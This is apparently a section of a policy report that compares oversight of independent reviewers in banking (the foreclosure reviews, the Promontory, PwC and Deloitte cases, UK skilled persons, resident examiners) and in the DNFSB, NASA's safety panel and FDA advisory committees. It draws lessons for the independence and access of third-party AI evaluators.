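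In January 2013 the regulators began to replace the reviews with payments that did not depend on finding harm. Under the new agreements, servicers sorted borrowers into categories and an administrator sent them cheques for between a few hundred dollars and $125,000. The administrator began sending cheques on 12 April and by mid-May had sent more than 3.9 million, worth over $3.4 billion, according to OCC's *Independent Foreclosure Review Payments Approach $2.2 Billion* (2013). All but one of the servicers, including two that had come under similar orders later, eventually left the file reviews. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) reports that together they owed $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers, an average of less than $900 each.

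This was faster, but it did not establish who had been wronged. Some people who had suffered no harm received money, and others may have received less than a finished review would have awarded them. The regulators negotiated the total using projections from the consultants' incomplete reviews.

The consultants' fees gave them a reason to keep working whatever they found, and the regulators' planning made the work longer, but the episode doesn't show that the consultants favoured the banks. In *Testimony of Daniel P. Stipano*, the OCC's deputy chief counsel admitted to the Senate that the agency had failed to appreciate the scale of the task or to plan it properly at the outset (Stipano, 2013).

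He also defended the use of consultants in general. The OCC had required banks to hire them in about 190 of its 600 formal enforcement actions from 2008 to 2012, mostly for narrower jobs at small banks. Over ten years, consultants checking for money laundering had prompted banks to file or correct thousands of reports, covering about $23 billion in suspicious activity. Consultants paid by banks can evidently find things that banks would rather not report, although the figures don't measure how much the consultants missed.

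### Deloitte, PwC and Promontory in New York

Between 2013 and 2015, New York's Department of Financial Services penalised three large consultants over their work for banks with sanctions or money-laundering problems.

| Consultant | Bank | Payment | Restriction on new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's financial advisory arm, June 2013 | Standard Chartered | $10 million | One year |
| PwC, August 2014 | Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ | $25 million | Two years, for its regulatory advisory unit |
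| Promontory, August 2015 | Standard Chartered | $15 million | Six months |

Accountancy Age's *Deloitte receives one-year ban on New York consulting work* reports that Deloitte had shown Standard Chartered confidential information about other clients. The New York Department of Financial Services also faulted Deloitte for dropping a recommendation from its report after the bank objected.

PwC's staff learned in the eleventh month of a twelve-month review that the bank had falsified information on wire transfers to countries under sanctions. According to Compliance Week, PwC's partners then gave in to pressure from the bank and removed references to the practice from the report. The department later made the bank pay as well, for misleading it through PwC. DW's *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi fine* (2014) gives the sum as $315 million, more than the $250 million the bank had already paid for the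 transactions themselves. None of the agreements between AI developers and their evaluators lets anyone fine a developer for pressuring an evaluator.

The most detailed evidence comes from the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015). Standard Chartered's lawyers had hired Promontory to identify payments that might have broken American sanctions and report to the authorities. Investigators spent two years reading internal emails and drafts and questioning seven current and former employees under oath.

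Investigators found that Promontory had softened its language. In one draft, the review would determine whether Iranian payments "might hide information" from the bank's New York branch or evade screening. In the final version, it would determine only whether the bank had treated those payments differently from others. At the bank's request, Promontory also deleted the names of certain branches and the value of the payments each had sent.

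Some of the bias lay in what Promontory chose to include. It used charts showing that potential violations at the bank's Jersey operation had fallen over time, but left out the charts for Dubai, where they had risen more than eightfold between 2001 and 2004. This selection could mislead a reader even if every chart in the report was accurate. A senior analyst had predicted in an email that the bank and its lawyers would push back hard against showing such "painful information".

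Promontory employees testified that the bank's lawyers wanted the word "violations" removed because it was too close to a legal term that the federal sanctions office used, and because consultants shouldn't make legal judgements. That is a reasonable explanation for removing the word, but it doesn't explain the missing charts. The investigators also found that Promontory discovered two sanctionable payments after submitting a report and never disclosed them, even in its later updates.

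The investigators needed the drafts and emails to discover most of this, because nobody would have noticed it by comparing the final reports with the law. METR and Redwood were far more candid than Promontory about the changes to their Hugging Face report, but no public body has read their drafts.

### How New York could punish a consultant

The OCC could order a bank to drop a consultant, but it had little power over the consultant itself. Stipano explained that to act against a consultant, the OCC had to prove knowing or reckless misconduct that seriously harmed the bank. In a 2008 case involving the accounting firm Grant Thornton, an appeals court added that the firm's work had to count as the "business of banking". The court held that an audit didn't qualify, even though the bank had hired Grant Thornton under an agreement with the OCC. The OCC asked Congress to change the law.

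Consultants need confidential supervisory information for much of their work, and New York law lets the state's Department of Financial Services decide who may see it. When the department published its findings on Promontory, it announced that it intended to deny the firm access until further notice. Promontory settled later that month. A body that controls access to something evaluators need can therefore discipline them even if it does not license them.

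The settlement was much milder than the threat. Promontory agreed to take on no new engagements that required such access for six months, but it kept its existing ones, and the department promised not to use the findings to refuse it access afterwards. Promontory paid $15 million, just over a quarter of the $54.5 million it had earned from the project. In the Gujarat model's terms, the loss from getting caught was modest, and the chance of getting caught was probably low too, since each case took a long investigation.

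Promontory's founder, Eugene Ludwig, had once run the OCC, and the firm employed many former senior regulators, as National Law Review notes. Such people know what a regulator needs to see and how it reads a report, which is valuable to a bank that hopes to avoid further questions.

### The OCC's standards for consultants

In November 2013 the OCC published *Use and Review of Independent Consultants in Enforcement Actions*, which sets standards for consultants hired in cases of serious lawbreaking, fraud or harm to consumers. The bank still proposes the consultant, but it can't proceed if the OCC objects. The bank must disclose all the work the consultant has done for it in at least the previous three years, and the share of the consultant's revenue that comes from the bank's fees. A consultant that has already reviewed the same transactions is disqualified.

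The contract must give the OCC all working papers and drafts on request and let it talk to the consultant in private. The bank and the consultant must immediately report any serious disagreement they can't resolve. Important changes to the plan or staff need the OCC's approval, and the OCC can order the bank to end the contract. If New York's regulator had held and used the same rights in 2010, it could have compared Promontory's drafts without waiting for an investigation.

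The Treasury's Office of Inspector General later checked five cases from the first 18 months and found that the OCC had generally followed its own rules, except that in one case a senior official had not reviewed the decision that a consultant was independent and qualified. Four of the five supervising offices could show continuing oversight of the consultant, and the fifth had a reasonable explanation. These results are reassuring about procedure, which the foreclosure review also had plenty of, but the inspector general did not test whether the consultants' findings were correct.

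### Skilled persons in Britain

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets British regulators require a report on a bank or other financial firm by a "skilled person", usually an accounting, legal or consulting firm. Originally the firm under review hired the skilled person with the regulator's approval. Since 2013 the regulator has also been able to appoint the skilled person itself and charge the firm. Kalkar and colleagues drew on these reviews for their proposed system of AI evaluators.

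In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used section 166 to have Promontory's British business, working with the accountants Mazars, examine how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small companies. Promontory reported in 2016 that the bank had often treated them inappropriately. The firm had softened its reports for Standard Chartered, but it wrote a damaging one when working for a regulator. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two projects involved different people, countries and subjects. It is consistent with the finding in Gujarat that the same auditors reported more honestly when the plant no longer hired them.

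The FCA published only a summary in November 2017, and the full report became public the following February only because a parliamentary committee published it. Giving a regulator control over an evaluator can remove one obstacle to publication but create another.

Section 166 also produced a closer parallel to the foreclosure review. From 2012 British banks agreed to compensate small businesses to which they had missold complicated interest-rate hedges. Skilled persons checked each bank's decisions. The scheme paid out about £2.2 billion, so case-by-case review can work on a smaller scale. But John Swift, a senior barrister who reviewed the scheme for the FCA, concluded in 2021 that the regulator had been wrong to exclude about a third of the sales on the ground that the customers were too sophisticated. The skilled persons, however careful, could not correct this because the regulator had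 set the scope.

Customers who disliked a decision had little recourse against the reviewer. Holmcroft Properties, a care home company, challenged KPMG's work as the skilled person checking Barclays. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2018 that the courts could not review this work because KPMG was not carrying out a public function. People harmed by an AI system that a private evaluator had wrongly passed could be in the same position.

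### Examiners who work inside banks

At the largest American banks, the OCC and the Federal Reserve assign teams of examiners to follow a single bank all year. The examiners read internal reports, attend meetings and question managers. They are public employees, and their agencies can order a bank to change its conduct. METR, which has staff at Anthropic, cannot order the company to change its conduct.

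After the financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a Columbia finance professor and former banker, to find out why the bank's supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described a culture in which examiners deferred to banks, feared contradicting their superiors and sought consensus in ways that weakened their conclusions. One employee told Beim's team that they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The report recommended hiring more outspoken examiners and encouraging dissent. Beim relied on interviews, which are good evidence of how staff experienced the culture but can't measure how often deference changed a decision. The New York Fed deserves credit for commissioning the report, but the public saw it only in 2011, when the official inquiry into the crisis released it.

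That October the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs. It dismissed her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts.

In one recording, Fed examiners discussed a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that a senior colleague considered legal but shady. They planned to press Goldman about it but raised it mildly. Afterwards, one of them worried that tough questions might discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals in future. METR and Redwood gave almost the same reason for some of their drafting decisions at OpenAI. The examiners had a legal right to Goldman's records and no fee to lose, so legal access and the absence of a fee do not completely protect evaluators from the wish to keep receiving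 information.

Segarra also said that her managers had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed rejected her allegations about its integrity and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit in 2014 because the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, without deciding who was right. The extracts show experienced officials hesitating where Beim had said they would, but a few hours of them can't establish how examiners usually behaved.

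### What changed at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve had already moved some power away from on-site examiners. A committee led from Washington came to coordinate supervision of the largest banks, and teams compared several banks on the same question. After the recordings appeared, the Federal Reserve Board ordered reviews of whether dissenting views reached decision-makers. Its inspector general reported in 2016 that examiners' willingness to speak up still varied between teams and depended heavily on their managers.

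Moves by staff from regulators to banks also caused trouble. In 2015 Goldman Sachs agreed to pay New York's regulator $50 million because an employee who had recently left the New York Fed had obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague there. Federal law already barred senior examiners from working for a bank within a year of leading its examination. In 2016 the Federal Reserve extended the rule to more of its staff.

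Supervisors also limit how long a lead examiner can stay at one bank, commonly to about five years, but rotation can leave a team with less knowledge of the bank. The Federal Reserve Board's inspector general found in 2014 that the New York Fed had identified risks in the JPMorgan office that later lost about $6 billion on the "London Whale" trades, but had not carried out the examinations it planned. A reorganisation in 2011 had replaced much of the team, which lost the knowledge of the people who moved.

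The strongest statistical evidence comes from rotating whole agencies. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank can't choose which one comes next. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this schedule to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans under federal examination, which suggests the difference affected more than the ratings. State supervisors may have been too lenient or federal ones too harsh, but the gap would not have been visible if only one agency had examined each bank.

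Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied the loss of examiners at the office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and four neighbouring states. In 1983 the office moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its examiners stayed behind. Examinations became less frequent, and the institutions took more risks than comparable ones elsewhere. This is good evidence that experienced examiners matter, and it suggests that an agency should not rotate them faster than it can train replacements. Neither study measures whether an individual examiner grows more lenient after years at the same bank.

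### Banking safeguards and AI evaluators

The three banking arrangements distribute power as follows.

| Question | US foreclosure review | UK skilled-person review | Resident examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluator? | The servicer, subject to the regulators' objection | The regulator, or the firm with its approval | The regulator |
| Who pays? | The servicer | The firm | The regulator, funded partly by fees on banks |
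| Who sets the scope? | The regulators' orders and the approved plan | The regulator | The regulator |
| Who receives the report? | The servicer and the regulators | The regulator and the firm | The regulator and the bank |
| Who may publish? | The regulators | The regulator, within confidentiality law | Findings are normally confidential |
| Who may sanction? | The regulators could have the consultant replaced | The regulator can reject a reviewer and penalise the firm | The regulator can discipline its staff and penalise the bank |

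AI evaluators have few of the protections that banking added after its failures.

| Safeguard in banking | Position in AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A regulator can reject the evaluator | Present where the European Commission appoints experts; absent from the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| A regulator can read drafts and working papers | No such right in those agreements |
| The evaluator discloses three years of past work for the client | AEF-1 has only a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts; the Commission considers at least 12 months of contracts |
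| Lead examiners rotate | No limit announced for METR's team at Anthropic; Apollo's stay at OpenAI lasts four months |
| A second team examines the same question | Not required; the AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks developers to embed several organisations |
| A waiting period before joining the examined company | California considered one and dropped it |

Rotation would be hard to adopt soon. METR's team at Anthropic has only six people, and replacing them every few months would lose much of what they learn. The experience at JPMorgan suggests that staggering departures would be safer than replacing a team all at once. A waiting period before evaluators could join the developer would lose less knowledge, though it might make recruitment harder in a field where people often change jobs.

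Review by a second team looks more useful, because it can catch honest errors as well as bias. Anthropic already has two outside reviewers for its August risk report, METR and SecureBio, but they cover different chapters and don't check each other's work. Anthropic could ask each to examine part of the other's chapter. It would have to give SecureBio more access than it has now and the right to publish any disagreement without Anthropic's approval.

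## Advisory bodies to US nuclear, space and drug agencies

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and the advisory committees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have advised US government agencies for decades. Unlike US bank examiners, they cannot issue orders or impose penalties when an agency ignores them. They do not oversee evaluators, so their history is evidence only about whether advisory bodies can last when nobody has to follow their advice, and whether anyone acts on it.

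All three still exist. The DNFSB has the strongest legal protection, but by late 2026 it was in the worst condition.

### How the energy secretary must answer the DNFSB

The US Energy Department owns the plants that build, service and dismantle nuclear weapons, and it also regulates their safety. During the Cold War it put production first. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an agency outside the department, to advise the energy secretary on protecting workers and the public. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, the board has about 110 staff, most of them technical, to cover some 100 facilities at ten sites. It bases inspectors at five of the sites and publishes their weekly reports. The President appoints the board's five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

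The DNFSB cannot write rules or fine anyone. Its most formal tool is a recommendation, which the secretary must answer in public. U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy* sets out the procedure:

1. The DNFSB sends the secretary a draft, and the secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The DNFSB sends the final recommendation and publishes it along with the secretary's correspondence. The public has 30 days to comment.
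3. Within 45 days of publication, the secretary accepts or rejects the recommendation in writing, in whole or in part, and publishes the answer. The DNFSB can allow up to 45 more days.
4. If the secretary rejects any part, the DNFSB either reaffirms its recommendation or revises it. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and send them to six congressional committees.
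5. The secretary has 90 days to produce a plan for whatever was accepted, and normally a year to carry it out. If the work takes longer, the secretary must explain the delay to Congress.

If the DNFSB decides that a threat is imminent or severe, it skips most of these steps and the President makes the decision.

The DNFSB's latest recommendation, from January 2024, was about the transport of radioactive material around Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory had not analysed some possible accidents, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. Most of the DNFSB's advice is less formal. In the 2024 fiscal year it sent 20 letters about safety problems, and in half of them it asked the department for a response.

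Rejecting a recommendation is harder than accepting it, because the secretary has to defend a rejection twice and explain it to Congress. After accepting, the secretary can still report that a plan has become impracticable because of its cost, or that it would interfere with the supply of weapons. A secretary who dislikes a recommendation therefore has some reason to accept it and then move slowly.

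The procedure is also slow, because its standard periods for the draft, the answer and the plan add up to 165 days. Kalkar and colleagues say that leading AI laboratories release a model every two months. At that rate, a developer would release two more models within those 165 days.

### Accepted recommendations and unfinished work

The Department of Energy rejected Recommendation 2019-2 from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), on the safety of buildings in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in weapons. An earlier, undated AllGov profile, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, had reported that the department had never formally rejected a recommendation. The DNFSB responded to the rejection by asking for a yearly report on safety improvements at the buildings, to keep some pressure on the department. The report due in April 2026 did not arrive.

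The acceptance rate overstates the department's record of acting on recommendations, because it counts those the department accepted but has not carried out. In Recommendation 2020-1, the DNFSB found that the department's own nuclear safety requirements were too weak and unclear. The secretary accepted the recommendation in 2021, according to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a presentation by a senior department official (Sosson, 2026). The department promised a new safety order by December 2024, and experts from industry, the department and the DNFSB helped draft it. In a report to Congress, Lee (2026) wrote that the department had said in May 2025 that it could not estimate when it would finish the order or two related standards.

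### The 2018 dispute over access

In 2017 Sean Sullivan, chairman of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), privately proposed that the White House abolish or shrink the board. Two outside reviews in 2018 described divisive and dysfunctional relations among its members that had damaged staff morale.

In May 2018 the Department of Energy issued Order 140.1, which limited what the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) could see. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) concluded that some of these limits had no basis in law and departed from long-standing practice. Through the order, the department attempted to make itself, rather than the DNFSB, responsible for deciding what access was appropriate.

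In December 2019, Congress sided with the DNFSB and replaced its right to "ready access" with a right to "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of the hazard category the department had given a building. The secretary may now refuse information only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for their duties. Twice a year, the DNFSB must tell Congress about any refusals, and the secretary must report the reasons.

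The department replaced its order in June 2020, but Nuclear News' *GAO* (2020) reported that the new version had not removed concerns about access. In February 2022 the two agencies signed a memorandum on how they would work together. Congress had given the advisory agency a stronger right to information 19 months after the original order, following the agency's complaints about losing access. The Public Oversight Board had no comparable law to rely on when audit firms withheld documents.

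But the same Act later hurt the DNFSB by barring most members from staying on after their terms expired. Their seats now become vacant even if nobody has chosen a replacement.

### One member out of five

The DNFSB needs three members for a quorum. DNFSB's *Press Releases* records that the board announced the loss of its quorum in October 2023. A new member, Patricia Lee, arrived in September 2024, but the chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving only Lee and Thomas Summers. Summers finished his term that October. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported that Lee was now the only member, with a term that ends in October 2027. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) noted that the board's five seats had not all been filled at once since before the pandemic.

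In October 2025 The Spokesman-Review reported that the DNFSB would be unable to issue formal recommendations from January 2026, after a year without a quorum. Lee was still its only member in July. The law requires the secretary to accept or reject the board's recommendations, but the board can no longer issue any.

The staff can still work. Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior officials, including the power to demand reports from the department, according to Exchange Monitor. But some department officials have cited the missing quorum as a reason for not answering. The DNFSB replies that the department's duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the board has.

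The twice-yearly reports to Congress show that access worsened quickly. Summers (2025) reported no refusals for the first half of 2025. Six months later, Lee reported no formal refusals but several delays. For the first half of 2026, the DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit refusals and called its problems with access "the most significant in its history". In that period, the department also delivered none of the due or overdue work it had promised on earlier recommendations.

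Some of the refusals followed a memorandum of 10 March 2026, which the DNFSB (2026) attached to a letter of complaint to the secretary. In it, Sosson and another senior official told site managers not to hand over anything they thought might fall outside the DNFSB's authority until headquarters had reviewed the request. The next day, the department paused its help with a DNFSB review of the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas, where a stray current could be very dangerous. DNFSB staff had requested 33 documents, and the DNFSB later told Congress that it could not carry out the review.

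The department's position has some basis, because many buildings at these sites are not defence nuclear facilities, the law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the DNFSB's functions, and officials want to discuss drafts privately. The department also typically gives the DNFSB more than 3,000 documents a year, according to Sosson's presentation.

But the law entitles the DNFSB to whatever it "considers necessary" for its work, including information on weapons. It also forbids the DNFSB to publish the department's internal deliberations, a rule that would make little sense if the DNFSB had no right to see them. The department has a stronger case for withholding information about buildings that have nothing to do with defence. Even then, if the department blacks out passages of a report, the DNFSB cannot judge whether they were irrelevant.

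An agency can obstruct oversight as effectively by delaying as by refusing. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada, where they had preliminary safety concerns. During that time, the Department of Energy's weapons agency conditionally approved exempting the laboratory from some fire safety requirements, although its own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The law requires reports to Congress on refusals but does not mention requests that the department leaves unanswered. The DNFSB now sensibly reports long-overdue requests as "constructive denials".

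On 13 August 2026 the Department of Energy announced that it had revised 46 directives and cancelled four more under its Project Velocity initiative. A month earlier, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) had complained that it could not see many of the draft safety rules. In a letter of 20 November, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the signatories asked the department's acting inspector general whether the changes had weakened safety and how much contractors had influenced them.

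*The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a November briefing, blamed the White House for failing to nominate enough DNFSB members. The association campaigns on nuclear weapons policy and Connery spoke at the briefing, but the DNFSB's own letters support the association's account of the refusals. Later that month, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the DNFSB's continuing problems at the Nevada site.

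The DNFSB's oversight has only partly lapsed, because the board still has staff, inspectors and a legal right to information. Weakening it did not require repealing a law, since an administration can leave its seats empty and its letters unanswered.

### NASA's safety panel before and after Columbia

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in 1968, the year after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts (NASA, 2026). NASA's administrator appoints up to nine members, who serve part time and depend on NASA for administrative support.

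In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently led the panel, told Congress that he had never been so concerned about the safety of the space shuttle. The following February the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Blomberg's warning, which was mainly about long-term underinvestment, was right about the shuttle programme's general condition but would not have led NASA to this fault.

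Days after the accident, *The New York Times* reported that NASA had removed five of the panel's nine members and two of its consultants after the panel warned of safety problems. Some of those removed suspected that NASA wanted to suppress criticism. NASA said it had wanted to bring in new people. Outsiders could not easily tell which was true, because NASA chose the people who advised it.

The board that investigated the accident concluded in August 2003 that the panel had little influence on NASA. All of the panel's members resigned in September, which allowed the administrator, Sean O'Keefe, to rebuild it. Within about two months he appointed a new panel led by Joseph Dyer, a retired vice-admiral. Unlike the Public Oversight Board, NASA's panel had a basis in law, so its seats still existed after the members resigned.

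In 2005, Congress strengthened NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel by requiring it to report annually to Congress as well as to NASA's administrator. The law also required the panel to assess how well NASA was following the Columbia investigators' recommendations. The panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) drew on quarterly public meetings, direct observation of NASA's work, and discussions with managers, employees and contractors.

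The panel is still willing to criticise NASA. In its 2025 report, it warned that budget cuts would leave NASA with its smallest workforce since 1960, according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. The panel feared that NASA was losing the technical expertise it needs to oversee its Moon missions safely. It also urged NASA to change how it buys services from private companies, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. NASA itself publicised the report in February 2026.

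*Chairman Babin Commends Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel’s 2025 Annual Report*, a statement in reply from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, thanked the panel and called for stronger accountability but promised no specific action. NASA's administrator could agree with everything the panel wrote about the workforce and still be unable to fix the problems it described, because staffing depends on budgets that the President proposes and Congress approves.

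### How often the FDA follows its committees

The FDA asks committees of outside doctors, scientists and patient or consumer representatives for advice on difficult decisions, such as whether to approve a drug whose benefits are uncertain. The FDA chooses the members, decides which products they review and writes the questions. The committees meet in public and usually vote, so people can compare their advice with what the FDA did.

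Audrey Zhang and two co-authors (2019) examined 376 FDA advisory committee meetings from 2008 to 2015 that included votes on drugs, medical devices and other products. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases, and in three-quarters of those the FDA was stricter. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided.

Joseph Daval and colleagues (2023) studied only prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021. The FDA acted in line with 262 of 298 votes (88%). It approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees had supported (97%), but also 20 of the 60 they had opposed. So when the FDA disagreed with its advisers on new drugs, it was usually more lenient than they were, the opposite of the pattern Zhang found. The range of products and the timing of the researchers' checks may explain part of the difference. If the FDA turns down a drug despite a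 favourable vote and approves it two years later, the case counts as agreement or disagreement depending on when the researchers check.

Neither study measures influence directly. FDA staff and committee members read much of the same evidence, and the committee sees the staff's analysis before it votes, so the two groups would often agree even if the FDA ignored the vote. A better test would compare the FDA's decision with what its staff had intended before the meeting, but the FDA does not usually record those intentions in a form outsiders can use.

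The best-known disagreement concerned aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020 the committee considered whether one favourable trial was good enough to serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway, on the ground that it reduced protein deposits in the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three members resigned in protest, but the approval stood until the manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024. (One of the three, Aaron Kesselheim, is a co-author of Daval's study, though its counts come from public records that others can check.)

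Daval and colleagues also found that the FDA had come to consult its drug committees much less often. The committees met 50 times in 2012 but 18 times in each of 2020 and 2021. Meetings with a vote on approving a new drug fell from 26 in 2012 to eight in 2021. A shortage of new drugs can't explain this, since the FDA's drug centre approved 39 in 2012 and 50 in 2021. The pandemic may have affected the 2020 and 2021 figures.

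Holding fewer meetings does not necessarily make the FDA's decisions worse. Meetings take months to prepare, and some drugs work so clearly that outside advice would add little. But the FDA itself decides when the evidence is clear enough to skip a meeting. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said he wanted to move away from committee votes on individual drugs altogether.

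A 2007 law was supposed to limit this discretion. Before approving a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA must either refer it to a committee or explain in its decision letter why it did not. The FDA can give a stock explanation that the application raised no significant questions of safety or effectiveness. The duty to explain is a weak constraint if nobody checks the explanation, and the committee that might have disagreed does not meet to review the application.

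### Legal features and survival

The three arrangements compare as follows.

| Question | DNFSB | NASA's safety panel | FDA drug committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a law require it to exist? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the FDA largely decides when they meet |
| Who appoints its members? | The President, with the Senate's approval | NASA's administrator | The FDA |
| Who pays? | Congress, through the DNFSB's own budget | NASA | The FDA |
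| Who sets the scope? | The DNFSB, within the law | The law and the panel; NASA can add tasks | The FDA |
| Who receives the advice? | The energy secretary and, in part, Congress | NASA and Congress | The FDA |
| Who may publish? | The DNFSB, except for protected information | The panel | Meetings and votes are public |
| Who may sanction? | Nobody at the DNFSB | Nobody on the panel | Nobody on the committees; the FDA can refuse approval |
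| Does it have its own staff? | About 110 people | NASA provides support | The FDA provides support |
| Does it have a right of access? | Yes, in law, though the department now disputes how far it extends | Depends largely on NASA's cooperation | Members see what the FDA and the company supply |
| Must anyone respond? | The secretary must accept or reject recommendations publicly, with reasons for a final rejection | No comparable procedure in law | The FDA must record its reasons and notify those affected |

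Survival is most clearly associated with a basis in statute. All three bodies have one. The company panel at DeepMind Health and the accountants' Public Oversight Board did not, and both closed within months of losing the support of the organisations they depended on. The comparison is biased, though, since these three are of interest because they lasted. Statutory advisers can also disappear. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science since the 1970s, but did not repeal the law that created it.

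The other features matter more to the quality of the advice. The DNFSB's staff have kept inspecting with four of the board's five seats empty, which a panel of part-time volunteers could hardly do. The board's right of access helped for most of three decades, but in 2026 its only way to enforce that right was to complain to Congress. NASA's panel has lasted more than half a century without a right of access or a formal duty on NASA to respond, but the Columbia investigators found it had little influence.

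Public reporting has been these bodies' most durable tool. The Energy Department has withheld documents from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board but has not stopped it from publishing a list of them, which Congress required after the 2018 dispute. A law could similarly require AI evaluators to publish every refused or overdue request for access. This would cost little and would not depend on the developer's agreement.

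Appointments are the DNFSB's weakest point. Congress could let members stay until their successors arrive, or allow the remaining members to issue recommendations when the President has nominated nobody for six months. Either change would prevent an administration from leaving seats empty to suspend its duty to respond to recommendations, though the first would not help when a member retires, as Connery did.
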